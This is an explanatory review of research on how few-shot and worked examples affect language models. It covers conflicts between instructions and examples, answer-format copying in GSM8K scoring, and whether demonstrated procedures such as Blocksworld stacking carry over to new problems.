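Examples can also change how a model reads an ambiguous question. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model that had not been instruction-tuned, gives a Russian question that literally asks how long crows lay eggs for. The developers meant it to ask about incubation. With no examples, the model answered that a crow lays four to six eggs. With one example, which asked for the year of Pushkin's birth, it answered with the breeding season. With two short examples, it gave the incubation time. The Pushkin example seems to have led the model to read a question about duration as one about dates, though this is a single anecdote.

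Reasoning models can find rules that fit every example but aren't what the user meant. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. The researchers asked for the rule in words as well as the new grid, then sorted the rules by whether they matched the intended idea, fit the examples in some other way, or did not fit them.

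In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule fit all the examples but gave the wrong grid for the new input. In another puzzle, the intended answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule picked the second-smallest of the least frequent values, which happened to give the right colour.

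At medium reasoning effort, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%, while people solved 73.0%. But the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. The comparison isn't quite even, because people saw pictures and the models saw tables of digits that stood for colours. Only a solver that sees the digits could infer a rule like "sort by colour number", which would fit the examples by accident, as alphabetical order did with the fruits.

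One way to detect such a rule is to test it on more inputs. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test inputs. They checked every puzzle by hand and corrected 6.2% because the examples were ambiguous or inconsistent. Even professional puzzle designers, and people who write programs to generate puzzles, produce examples that fit more than one rule. The best open-weight reasoning model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, got 63.5% of individual grids right, but every model solved all ten inputs on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

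If mistakes were independent across grids, a model that was right 63.5% of the time would get ten out of ten on only about 1% of puzzles. If it got every grid right when it had inferred the rule and every grid wrong when it hadn't, the figure would be about 63%. The real figure is in between, so the errors probably come both from partly correct rules and from mistakes in applying correct ones. A user can learn more from inputs for which the likely rules give different outputs than from one or two good outputs.

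### Replies that contradict the instruction

An instruction would settle most of these cases, as long as the model follows it. OpenAI advises users to make examples match their instructions closely, and several experiments from 2026 measured what happens when the two don't match.

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, set up conversations in which the user gave an instruction once, such as answering every question with "USA". They then inserted between 1 and 50 earlier replies that did something else, such as answering "EU" each time. Finally, the user asked a new question and the model answered freely. Some instructions required a fixed phrase, while others required varied output, such as translating each question into Russian when the inserted replies were in French.

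They tested 13 models, with 35 sets of questions for each number of replies. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over 12 conversation lengths, and how many contrary replies it took for that rate to fall to half or below.

| Model | Fixed phrase: followed | Replies needed | Varied task: followed | Replies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | over 50 | 70% | 22 |
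| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| Mean of all 13 | 27% | 7 | 43% | 12 |

Every model followed at least some instructions much less often as the contrary replies accumulated. Results varied widely between models, and size doesn't explain the differences. Llama 3.3 followed the instruction almost perfectly with fixed phrases, while a Qwen model more than three times as large almost always switched to the pattern in the contrary replies.

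General ability doesn't explain these rates well either. With fixed phrases, the rates had no significant correlation with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, or IFBench, a test of following instructions. With varied tasks, the correlation was 0.35 for GPQA and 0.55 for IFBench, the second just short of significance. With only 13 models, a correlation needs to be about 0.55 to be significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate link.

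The two models in which Camassa and Shiller could switch on written reasoning followed the instruction much more often with it on. GPT-5.2 then followed it 64% of the time with fixed phrases and 92% with varied tasks. Hermes-4 went from almost never following it to 68% with fixed phrases and 60% with varied tasks. The kind of further training also mattered. In OLMo 3.1, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training, training on people's preferences between answers raised the rate on varied tasks from 4% to 22%, and later reinforcement learning on checkable answers did not raise it further.

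### One sentence after a redefinition

Contrary evidence can affect a model even if it appears only once and doesn't look like an example. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one ordinary word as another, then gave it a sentence to complete. They used 30 words, which make 870 ordered pairs.

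Suppose the instruction is to interpret "letter" as "mouse", and the sentence to complete is "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the natural word (here "mouse") from 18% to 2%. The researchers then added one more sentence, without comment, between the instruction and the completion. The sentences below briefly illustrate the four kinds of added sentence.

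| Added sentence | How it uses the words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The letter eats crumbs. | As the instruction says | "Letter" stays as likely as before |
| She mailed the letter. | "Letter" keeps its old meaning | "Letter" becomes less likely, but "mouse" doesn't overtake it |
| The mouse eats crumbs. | The animal keeps its old name | "Mouse" overtakes "letter" |
| She mailed the mouse. | The reverse of the instruction | "Mouse" overtakes "letter" |

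Without the instruction, the same sentences had very little effect. "The letter eats crumbs" on its own did not lead the model to call a mouse a letter and, if anything, made "mouse" slightly more likely, by about 5 percentage points. The sentences therefore seem to matter as evidence about the instruction, not as instructions themselves. The third row is a problem for users because "The mouse eats crumbs" is ordinary English. A user who defines a special term and then lapses into normal usage could undo the definition without noticing.

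Goworek and Dubossarsky tested a single model of moderate size and didn't let it reason before answering. They also told the model to read "letter" as "mouse", for example, but measured whether it wrote "letter" when it meant a mouse, which isn't quite the same thing. They tried four other wordings on 56 pairs and found the same general pattern. One of those wordings told the model to change only how it understood the words, not how it used them. A model that followed that instruction exactly would have kept writing "mouse" throughout, so the completions are a better measure of how context changes the output than of whether the model obeyed.

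### Examples that contradict each other

A single bad example can cause trouble even when it contradicts no instruction. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave models arithmetic examples with an unknown operator. If "3 ? 5" gives 8 and "6 ? 2" gives 8, the operator is probably addition. A second task used invented vocabulary, and the model had to work out, for instance, which nonsense word meant "red". Without examples, the models did no better than chance on either task, so they had to rely on the examples in the prompt.

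The researchers then corrupted one example, for instance by multiplying where the others added. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when seven of eight examples were right. The size of the drop also depended on the wrong example's position, though position was irrelevant to the task.

A learner that allows for an occasional mistake in the examples should follow the seven uncorrupted ones. But when the corrupted example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer usually came from the corrupted operator. This was true of 81% of such errors for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. In these cases, the models had picked up the minority rule and applied it, rather than just being confused by the noise.

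Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal vectors and detected both the correct and the corrupted operator in the early and middle layers. When they decoded predictions from each layer, neither operator had much probability until the late layers, where both gained it at once. They also found attention heads that gave certain positions too much weight, and later heads that shifted support towards the wrong operator. Switching off a few of these heads improved accuracy by over 10%. So at least part of the problem lies in how the models weigh the examples, not in a failure to detect the correct operator. But the four models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones may not fail in the same way.

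### Falling back on the usual task

Models can fail to follow an instruction even when the prompt contains no examples. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models no examples and asked them to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give twice the answer to a sum. A model that falls back on the usual task will give the ordinary answer instead.

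Simply counting such answers would be misleading, because a model that can't do the sum will rarely return the ordinary answer. The researchers therefore counted only the items that each model got right under the normal instruction:

failure rate = P(usual answer under the unusual instruction | usual answer under the normal instruction)

When asked for a wrong answer to reading-comprehension questions for middle-school students, the model with 0.8 billion parameters gave the right answer 95.7% of the time, and the one with 27 billion did so 4.2% of the time. Picking at random from four options would give the right answer about 25% of the time, so the small model was identifying the right answer rather than guessing. The failure rate fell from 79.8% to 0.5% on one set of science questions and from 70.6% to 1.4% on another.

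Larger models did not always do better. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the 27-billion-parameter model solved 97% of the problems normally but returned the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model. The medium-sized models were also the most sensitive to the wording of the instruction. These were Qwen models that had to answer immediately, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

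This makes other experiments harder to interpret. If a model sees examples with flipped labels but keeps answering in the usual way, it may have misread the examples, or it may have trouble departing from a familiar task even when the user describes the new one clearly. Testing the model with a prompt that states the unusual task and gives no examples can distinguish these explanations.

### Disobedience or a reasonable reading

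A user asks for translations into Russian, receives 43 translations into French, and never complains. Someone who then took over the conversation might reasonably suspect that the user wanted French all along.

In one of Camassa and Shiller's conversations, Hermes-4 noted the clash several times in its reasoning, supposed that the user had made a mistake in the instruction, and gave French. In another, its reasoning settled on "USA" as the right answer, but the model then output "EU". Both count in the results as following the pattern, although the first looks like an interpretation of the user's wishes and the second can't be one.

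When a user asks for Russian but doesn't correct replies in French, their silence can be evidence that they want French. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1 in 100 users who ask for Russian named it by mistake and want French. A user who wants Russian lets each French reply pass half the time, and a user who wants French always does. After n uncorrected French replies, the odds are 99 × (1/2)ⁿ to 1 in favour of Russian. They are still about 3 to 2 after six replies, but French is slightly more likely after the seventh. The silence is not evidence if the user isn't reading the replies. Otherwise, on almost any such numbers, 43 uncorrected replies could justify a switch, but one could not. With fixed phrases, four of the 13 models had already dropped to half or below after a single contrary reply, which is hard to defend as a careful reading of what the user wanted.

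There is more reason to trust the examples in a few-shot prompt than Camassa and Shiller's replies that contradicted the instruction, because the user normally wrote or chose the examples. Those replies looked like the model's own earlier answers, so they show at most what the user tolerated.

One way to test whether models are only inferring the user's wishes from the earlier replies is to tell them where those replies came from. In a follow-up with the "USA" instruction, Camassa and Shiller warned six models that their earlier answers would be set in advance and that they should follow the instruction once this stopped. If that inference were the only cause, the warning should have ended the problem, but the results were mixed. Gemma-3 12B went from following the instruction 14% of the time to 54%, and Gemma-3 27B from 8% to 35%. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only from 7% to 11%, and Llama 3.3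 fell from 100% to 52%.

A good deal of pattern-following remained even when the replies carried no information about the user's wishes. The reduction is harder to interpret because the warning also repeated the instruction and told the model to take care. A fair control would repeat the instruction just as firmly without saying where the replies came from. The follow-up was also small, with 15 trials per setting, and the average gain of 8 points across the six models was not statistically significant.

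Another way to test whether a model is copying earlier replies or working out what the user wants is to vary how repetitive those replies are while keeping the conflict the same. Camassa and Shiller did this with two extra tasks. In one, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", while the inserted replies all read "economics". In the other, it had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about animals while the earlier replies were about geography, or the reverse. If a model is working out what the user wants, the contrary replies should influence it about equally in both tasks. But GPT-5.2 without reasoning followed the classification instruction 17% of the time and the two writing instructions 79% and 94% of the time. Gemma-3 27B showed a smaller gap in the same direction. This suggests copying, since a single repeated word is easier to copy than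 a varied paragraph. Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern, following the classification instruction 93% of the time and the writing instructions 51% and 73% of the time, so copying can't fully explain the results for every model.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to write a fixed phrase 87% of the time when the phrase agreed with its training, as in "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round", and 6% of the time when the phrase contradicted it. The model may have been reluctant to write the contradictory phrases. But a sensible reader would also be quicker to suspect a mistake in an instruction to write "The earth is flat". The content of the instruction is less useful for telling these explanations apart, because both predict the same gap.

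Asking the model directly also has limits. Camassa and Shiller had models predict, just before the final question, whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. Llama 3.3 predicted in 14% of cases that it would follow the instruction, but followed it in 93%. Asking also changed some models' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally followed fixed-phrase instructions 41% of the time, but did so 14% of the time after making a prediction. Asking for a rule together with the answer worked better for Beger and colleagues, who found that the two agreed in over 90% of the cases they checked. A stated rule is therefore decent evidence of how the model interpreted the task, but not of why it chose that rule over another.

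How much an example reveals also depends on why someone chose it. *Showing versus Doing*, a study of how people teach by demonstration, uses a grid with several possible goals. A person who only wants to reach a goal can take either of two equally short routes. According to the study's model of teaching, a person who also wants an observer to work out the goal should take the route that fits fewer of the other goals. By the same logic, carefully chosen examples deserve more trust than examples copied from the top of a spreadsheet. A language model usually can't tell which kind it has been given. Researchers could test whether it treats the two kinds differently by keeping the instruction and examples fixed and changing only a sentence about who picked the examples and why.

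A model that detects a conflict could follow the instruction and mention the mismatch, or ask for clarification. Models seem to do this rarely by default. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models instructions that contradicted each other and found that at most 2.92% of the replies they analysed for this flagged or hedged the conflict. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports that telling models to look out for conflicts got them to point out contradictions and ask for clarification, but they also began asking when there was nothing to clarify.

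## What worked examples teach: format or method

A worked example shows the steps from an input to its output, so a model might learn a method from it. But the model could also learn something simpler, such as to reason before answering or to introduce the final number with a particular phrase. Higher accuracy with worked examples doesn't by itself show which of these the model learned.

In 2022 researchers began testing worked examples with deliberately altered steps. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, wrote examples with invalid reasoning, and the model still reached at least 80% of its performance with valid reasoning. Performance fell much more when the steps were irrelevant to the question or in the wrong order. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, found that models did about as well when abstract symbols replaced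 the numbers in the examples, and that the patterns in the examples did not have to be factually correct. These results resemble the finding that random labels barely lower accuracy in classification. They suggest that the steps showed the models what sort of reasoning to write, while the models supplied the arithmetic themselves.

Later models usually reason without a demonstration, which leaves less for worked examples to add.

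### An error in the scoring

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, asked whether worked examples still help these later models with mathematics. They tested Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and added two older models for comparison. The test sets were GSM8K, which has 1,319 grade-school word problems that typically take three or four steps, and MATH, which has 5,000 problems from high-school competitions. In every prompt, with or without examples, they told the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer inside the typesetting command that draws a box around it.

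Worked examples at first seemed to help on GSM8K because they led models to put their answers where common evaluation programs look for them. These programs take the last number in the output as the model's answer. Without examples, models often boxed their answers, as the prompt asked, and the program could misread them. If a model boxed 18 and then added "for all 3 children", the program recorded 3. The worked examples ended with "So the answer is" and a number, so when models copied this ending, the last number was their answer.

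Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the number in the box, and the zero-shot scores rose above all the others. This first comparison was not quite fair to the prompts with examples, because they had corrected only the zero-shot scores. They then applied the correction to every prompt and tried seven ways of selecting eight examples, such as at random or by how complex the solutions were. Prompts with examples mostly scored the same as zero-shot or lower. When the researchers varied the number of examples, a few prompts on GSM8K beat zero-shot, but only by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly three problems. On MATH, nearly every prompt with examples did worse.

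Some weaker models still improved significantly with worked examples after the correction, including Llama 2 and the original Qwen, both with 7 billion parameters, and the smallest Llama 3.2 model, which has 1 billion. The examples must therefore have helped these models solve the problems and not just present the answers. Size alone doesn't explain which models benefit, since a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did best without examples. Cheng and colleagues suspect that recent models have seen so much step-by-step reasoning in training that a demonstration adds little.

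### Masked and scrambled examples

Cheng and colleagues replaced parts of a worked example with "xxx" to find out which parts mattered. The table shows these replacements in the problem about Roger's tennis balls.

| Version | Question | Working | Closing phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | How many tennis balls does Roger have? | 5 + 6 = 11 | So the answer is … |
| Question masked | xxx | 5 + 6 = 11 | So the answer is … |
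| Question and working masked | xxx | xxx | So the answer is … |
| Everything masked | xxx | xxx | xxx |

Scores fell with each additional mask. The closing phrase still helped when it was all that remained, and scores returned to the zero-shot level when everything was masked. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the examples guide the format of the answer and not the reasoning. However, they used the original scoring, under which a higher score can mean more correct answers or more answers that the program could read. The test shows that the closing phrase matters, but it can't rule out that the working helped too.

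In a second test, the researchers compared ordinary worked examples with solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They then replaced half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffled the words or masked everything. These changes made little difference in most settings for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, and the largest model sometimes did slightly better with half of the tokens missing. Intact solutions from the stronger models generally worked better than ordinary worked examples, but they seldom beat a prompt with no examples. The Qwen2.5 models also didn't start checking their own work, as DeepSeek-R1 does.

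Cheng and colleagues infer that strong models tend to ignore worked examples and rely on the instruction. Their error counts suggest that "ignore" is too strong. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight examples, but it got only 91 problems wrong both times. Adding the examples therefore corrected 92 answers and introduced 91 new errors. A trivial change of wording might have done as much, because a small difference early in a solution can alter everything after it. The model clearly responded to the examples, but these counts don't show that it learned anything from them.

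The researchers also found that Qwen2.5-7B gave the examples little attention, both in a single head and on average over all heads in each layer. But an average could easily hide a few heads that account for most of the examples' effect, as a few heads did in Todd and colleagues' experiments with function vectors.

### Losing accuracy by imitation

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found a case where worked examples substantially hurt performance. They tested three models on GSM8K: Mathstral-7B, which Mistral AI tuned for mathematics, and the general-purpose models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some prompts contained only the problem, while others added "Let's think step by step". The rest included 1 to 16 randomly chosen worked examples, with solutions from either the dataset or the model itself. The researchers averaged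 the results over ten runs.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Rows marked "best" give the highest score across the numbers of examples tested, which slightly overstates the accuracy of prompts with examples.

| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Best with dataset solutions | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
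| Best with the model's own solutions | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |
| Best with its own solutions to "Let's think step by step" prompts | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

A model can pick up a method from worked examples and do worse because of it. Mathstral lost almost 10 points when the examples came from the dataset but almost nothing when they were its own solutions, so the drop wasn't caused by the mere presence of examples or the space they took up in the prompt. Mathstral probably imitated the method in the human-written solutions, which suited it less well than its own. Pushkin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar effect in Ministral-8B, which seemed to copy oversimplified reasoning from its examples.

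Dataset examples lowered Qwen's score by only about one point compared with no examples. Pushkin and colleagues write that Qwen never scored above 83.4% with these prompts, which would make the loss about five points, but their results table includes a score of 87.6%.

Llama gained 13 points from dataset examples. Pushkin and colleagues give a problem that shows why a general-purpose model might need them. Someone has 10 litres of an orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre, and adds the rest to 15 litres of a pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The model must work out how much water is in the mixture. Mathstral computed 9 × 2/3 = 6 and 15 × 3/5 = 9, then added them to get 15 litres. Llama first answered "16 liters", reached 15 in its explanation, subtracted the spilled litre a second time, and ended with 16 again.

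A worked example discourages this by putting the steps before the answer. "Let's think step by step" has the same effect, and Llama scored 81.4% with it, higher than with any prompt that used dataset examples. This suggests that Llama gained mainly from being led to reason first. If the examples also taught it something about solving word problems, the benefit was too small to show up in these scores.

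Llama could also copy flaws in its own solutions. It scored 72.8% with 16 of its unprompted solutions as examples, well below its score with four. The researchers had kept only solutions with correct final answers, but some had gaps in the reasoning or continued after the problem was solved. Removing such flaws raised Llama's scores by 0.7 to 2.2 points but made little difference for the other two models.

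These results also affect how to read published benchmark scores, since developers often test new models with worked examples. Mistral AI reported 77.1% for Mathstral on GSM8K, which is 6.7 points below the score Pushkin and colleagues measured when they gave the model only the problem. A researcher who compared a new prompting method with the official figure could credit the method with a gain that came from leaving out the examples.

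### How many examples it takes to convey a format

In the GSM8K dataset, each solution ends with four hash signs followed by the answer. Pushkin and colleagues scored the same outputs in two ways. First, a rule-based program looked for the hash signs and counted an answer as invalid if it couldn't find them. Second, the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number. The results below are percentages for Qwen with dataset examples and no format instruction.

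| Examples | Correct, rule-based scoring | Invalid, rule-based scoring | Correct when asked for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 96.5 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 16.1 | 86.4 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 4.6 | 84.5 |

Qwen learned from the extra examples to write the hash signs rather than how to do mathematics. Its accuracy under rule-based scoring rises from 3% to 81%, but the last column shows that it was solving the problems all along. Among the answers that the program could read, between about 84% and 88% were correct however many examples the prompt contained.

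Models needed far fewer examples when the prompt stated the answer format in words. With that instruction and one example, Qwen scored 83.3% under the rule-based scoring, better than it did with 16 examples and no instruction. Llama's score with one example rose from 10.6% to 79.0% when the researchers added the instruction. The reason may be that chat training gives these models a strong prior for their own way of ending an answer. An explicit instruction is much stronger evidence against that prior than one example ending in hash signs.

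Using the dataset's format may also lower accuracy. When Pushkin and colleagues asked for the final number, so that format didn't affect the score, Qwen got 86.9% with one example and 83.4% with the same example plus the format instruction. Mathstral was the quickest to copy the hash signs, with only 17.3% of its answers invalid after one example, and it also lost the most accuracy when given dataset examples. Perhaps a model that readily copies how a solution ends also copies the rest of it, though three models are too few to establish this.

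Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier on problems that most of those models could already solve. GSM8K measures task recognition, as defined earlier, because a model that knows how to solve word problems has no method to learn from the prompt. A finding that worked steps don't help is much less surprising on GSM8K than it would be on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle that researchers use to test whether a model can apply a demonstrated procedure to new problems.

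### Examples in other tasks

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models could name the winner of a penalty shootout from commentary on its five shots per side. The prompt stated the rules in full, but some versions changed them so that a miss scored a point, the lowest score won, or the players shot a net at a ball. Average accuracy was 94.6% without examples and 81.8% with three examples.

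The comparison was uneven because the researchers took the questions for the few-shot test from the half that had been harder for the models. Even if every zero-shot error had been in that half, accuracy on it would have been about 89%. The choice of questions therefore probably explains less than half of the drop.

Adding examples lowered performance by 11.8 points with the ordinary rules and by 12.1 to 14.6 points with the altered ones, so most of the drop can't be explained by Albright and colleagues' suggestion that examples can interfere with following unusual rules. Another possible cause is the layout of the examples, which were question-and-answer pairs followed by an "A:" for the model to complete. If the sample answers gave only the winner, a model that copied their format would have skipped the counting, despite the instruction to reason first.

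The size of the effect varied widely. When a miss scored a point, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters fell from 48% to 7%. When the lowest score won, GPT-4.1 mini rose from 78% to 98%. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Nvidia's Nemotron, were perfect without examples but averaged between 91% and 99% with them, depending on the rules. Although the paper is from 2026, its models date from 2024 to mid-2025.

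*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026), a text-classification benchmark, includes one somewhat newer model, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. It compared prompts with no examples and prompts with four, asking each model either to answer directly or to think step by step first. The table shows how many points the examples added to macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

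| Task | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, step by step | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news item | +0.7 | +1.4 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Type of question | +0.8 | +1.1 | −3.5 | +10.0 |
| Sentiment of a film review | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +2.2 |
| Irony in tweets | +0.8 | +3.2 | +16.6 | +12.1 |
| Sarcasm in tweets | +1.0 | +2.9 | +10.3 | +10.1 |

GPT-5.2 improved a little on every task. Some of these gains are too small to mean much. On the question-type test, its accuracy with direct answers rose by 0.6 points, or three questions out of 500. The larger gains were for irony and sarcasm, though its direct answers on those tasks improved no more than on the others. People disagree about what counts as sarcasm, and the word alone doesn't specify where a particular dataset draws the line, so the examples may have helped by showing this. But that should have improved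 direct answers too. Perhaps the model had to reason in writing to use the examples, though one model and two datasets are too little evidence to settle this.

Qwen3-8B had much more room to improve. Answering directly without examples, it judged only 32.1% of the sarcasm tweets correctly, worse than a coin toss. Four examples raised this to 43.9%, and step-by-step reasoning without examples raised it to 58.6%. With both, it reached 72.2%, so for this model the examples and the reasoning each improved on what the other achieved alone.

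Step-by-step prompting was a good substitute for examples on GSM8K, but it isn't always. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) asked 28 models questions such as whether "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" allow someone to infer "defeasibly" that Tweety flies. A defeasible conclusion is one that new information could overturn, such as learning that Tweety is a penguin. Examples modestly improved some models' answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by about 11% on average among the models that had done well without it, though the effect varied widely between models.

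Much of the difficulty in this task is knowing which standard of inference to apply. Many of the models misread statements like "Birds fly" as "All birds fly" or treated defeasible inference as strict deduction. A model that starts from the wrong standard may apply it more thoroughly when it reasons at length. An example with the right answer gives the model at least some evidence of which standard the user intends.

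### When examples are worth including

Model developers used to recommend examples almost without reservation. In older guidance, Anthropic said that more examples meant better performance, and Google advised users to always include them. Google Cloud now lists examples as an optional part of a prompt and says its Gemini models often do well on straightforward tasks without any prompt engineering. In its advice for reasoning models, written when o3 and o4-mini were current, OpenAI tells users to try a prompt without examples first, then add a few if their output requirements are more complex.

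Anthropic is still the most favorable to examples. Its current guide recommends three to five, covering both typical and unusual cases, and suggests tagging them so that Claude can distinguish them from instructions. It also says users can include sample thinking in their examples and Claude will adopt that style in its own thinking. Cheng and colleagues saw no such transfer when they gave DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to Qwen2.5 models, but those models had no comparable training in long reasoning.

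The companies largely agree on what examples are for. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* says they help set the format, phrasing and scope of responses, and insists on clear instructions alongside them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* advises keeping examples that "encode a product requirement or correct a measured gap". It reports that shorter system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% in some internal coding tests and cut the number of tokens by 41–66%. These prompts also had fewer repeated instructions and simpler tool descriptions, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from removing examples. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 consists mostly of sample instructions, but for visual work it recommends a reference image for details that are hard to describe in words.

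A text example is also worth including when a requirement is hard to put into words. "Put the answer after four hash signs" is easy to say, and on GSM8K an instruction like it worked better than a dozen examples. It is much harder to describe the tone of a company's replies to complaints, or the line between a "minor" and a "major" fault in a repair shop's records. In such cases the examples contain information that the model can't get any other way. Small or older models may also need examples that show the reasoning, even for ordinary arithmetic.

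If a user does want worked examples, the results from Pushkin and colleagues favor solutions written by the model itself. Their procedure was simple:

1. Collect problems with known answers, and have the model solve each one after the words "Let's think step by step".
2. Discard every solution whose final answer is wrong.
3. Put a few of the remaining solutions in the prompt as worked examples.

Llama scored 84.4% with 16 examples made this way and 81.4% with "Let's think step by step" alone. Qwen gained 0.7 points and Mathstral lost 0.9, so the procedure is hardly worth the effort for a model that already reasons well.

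A user can also check what existing worked examples contribute by running three versions of a prompt on the same inputs. The first keeps the examples unchanged. The second replaces their reasoning steps with a placeholder but still tells the model to reason before it answers. The third replaces the examples with a sentence describing the output format. If all three do equally well, the user can delete the examples to save tokens. If only the first does well, the reasoning steps matter, and their accuracy is worth checking line by line. Fifty inputs can reveal a loss as large as 20 points, but detecting differences of one or two points, like most of those for GPT-5.2, would take thousands.

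## How far a demonstrated procedure carries over to new problems

A worked example that adds two three-digit numbers also shows, in principle, how to add two nineteen-digit numbers. A model that has learned the procedure should be able to do the longer sum, while one that has only learned what a solution looks like should start to fail once the problems are larger than those in the examples. Two experiments that tested models this way led to nearly opposite conclusions. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, argue that examples of block stacking taught GPT-4 and similar models no general procedure. Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, taught an older model to add numbers almost four times as long as those in its examples.

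### A ladder of prompts for block stacking

Blocksworld is a puzzle about lettered blocks on a table, some stacked in towers. The solver gets a starting arrangement and a goal, such as A on C and B on A, and must list the moves that lead from one to the other. Only one block can move at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. One procedure that solves every problem is to unstack all the towers onto the table, then build the goal towers from the bottom up. This never takes more than twice as many moves as the shortest plan.

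Stechly and colleagues wrote five prompts, running from the most general to the most specific:

1. The words "let's think step by step", with no examples. This suits any task.
2. Examples that check every move against the rules, giving the arrangement before the move, the reason the move is legal, and the arrangement after it. These suit any planning problem in the same formal language.
3. Examples that take all the towers apart and rebuild them. These suit any Blocksworld problem.
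4. Examples in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. These suit only stacking problems of that kind.
5. Stacking examples whose goals always run in alphabetical order.

For each prompt, the researchers compared the problems it did help with to those it should help with if the model learned what the examples demonstrate, and found a large gap. The third prompt should work on every Blocksworld problem, but worked examples brought no meaningful improvement except on the narrowest sets of problems, and the models did not succeed with more than a handful of blocks.

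In a second test, the researchers gave every model the same 261 stacking problems, with goal stacks of 3 to 20 blocks. These need very little reasoning, because the solver only has to find the bottom block and then add the others in the order given in the goal. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
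| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| General examples, plan only | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Examples that check each move | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Examples of the general algorithm | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Stacking examples, plan only | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Stacking examples with reasoning | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

The reasoning in the examples mattered far more here than on GSM8K. GPT-4 solved 8.8% of the problems after seeing stacking examples that gave only the plans, and 59.3% after seeing examples that included the reasoning. Format can't explain much of that gap, because both kinds of example end in the same sort of plan. Simply reasoning first can't explain much of it either, because "let's think step by step" raised GPT-4's score by only about one point.

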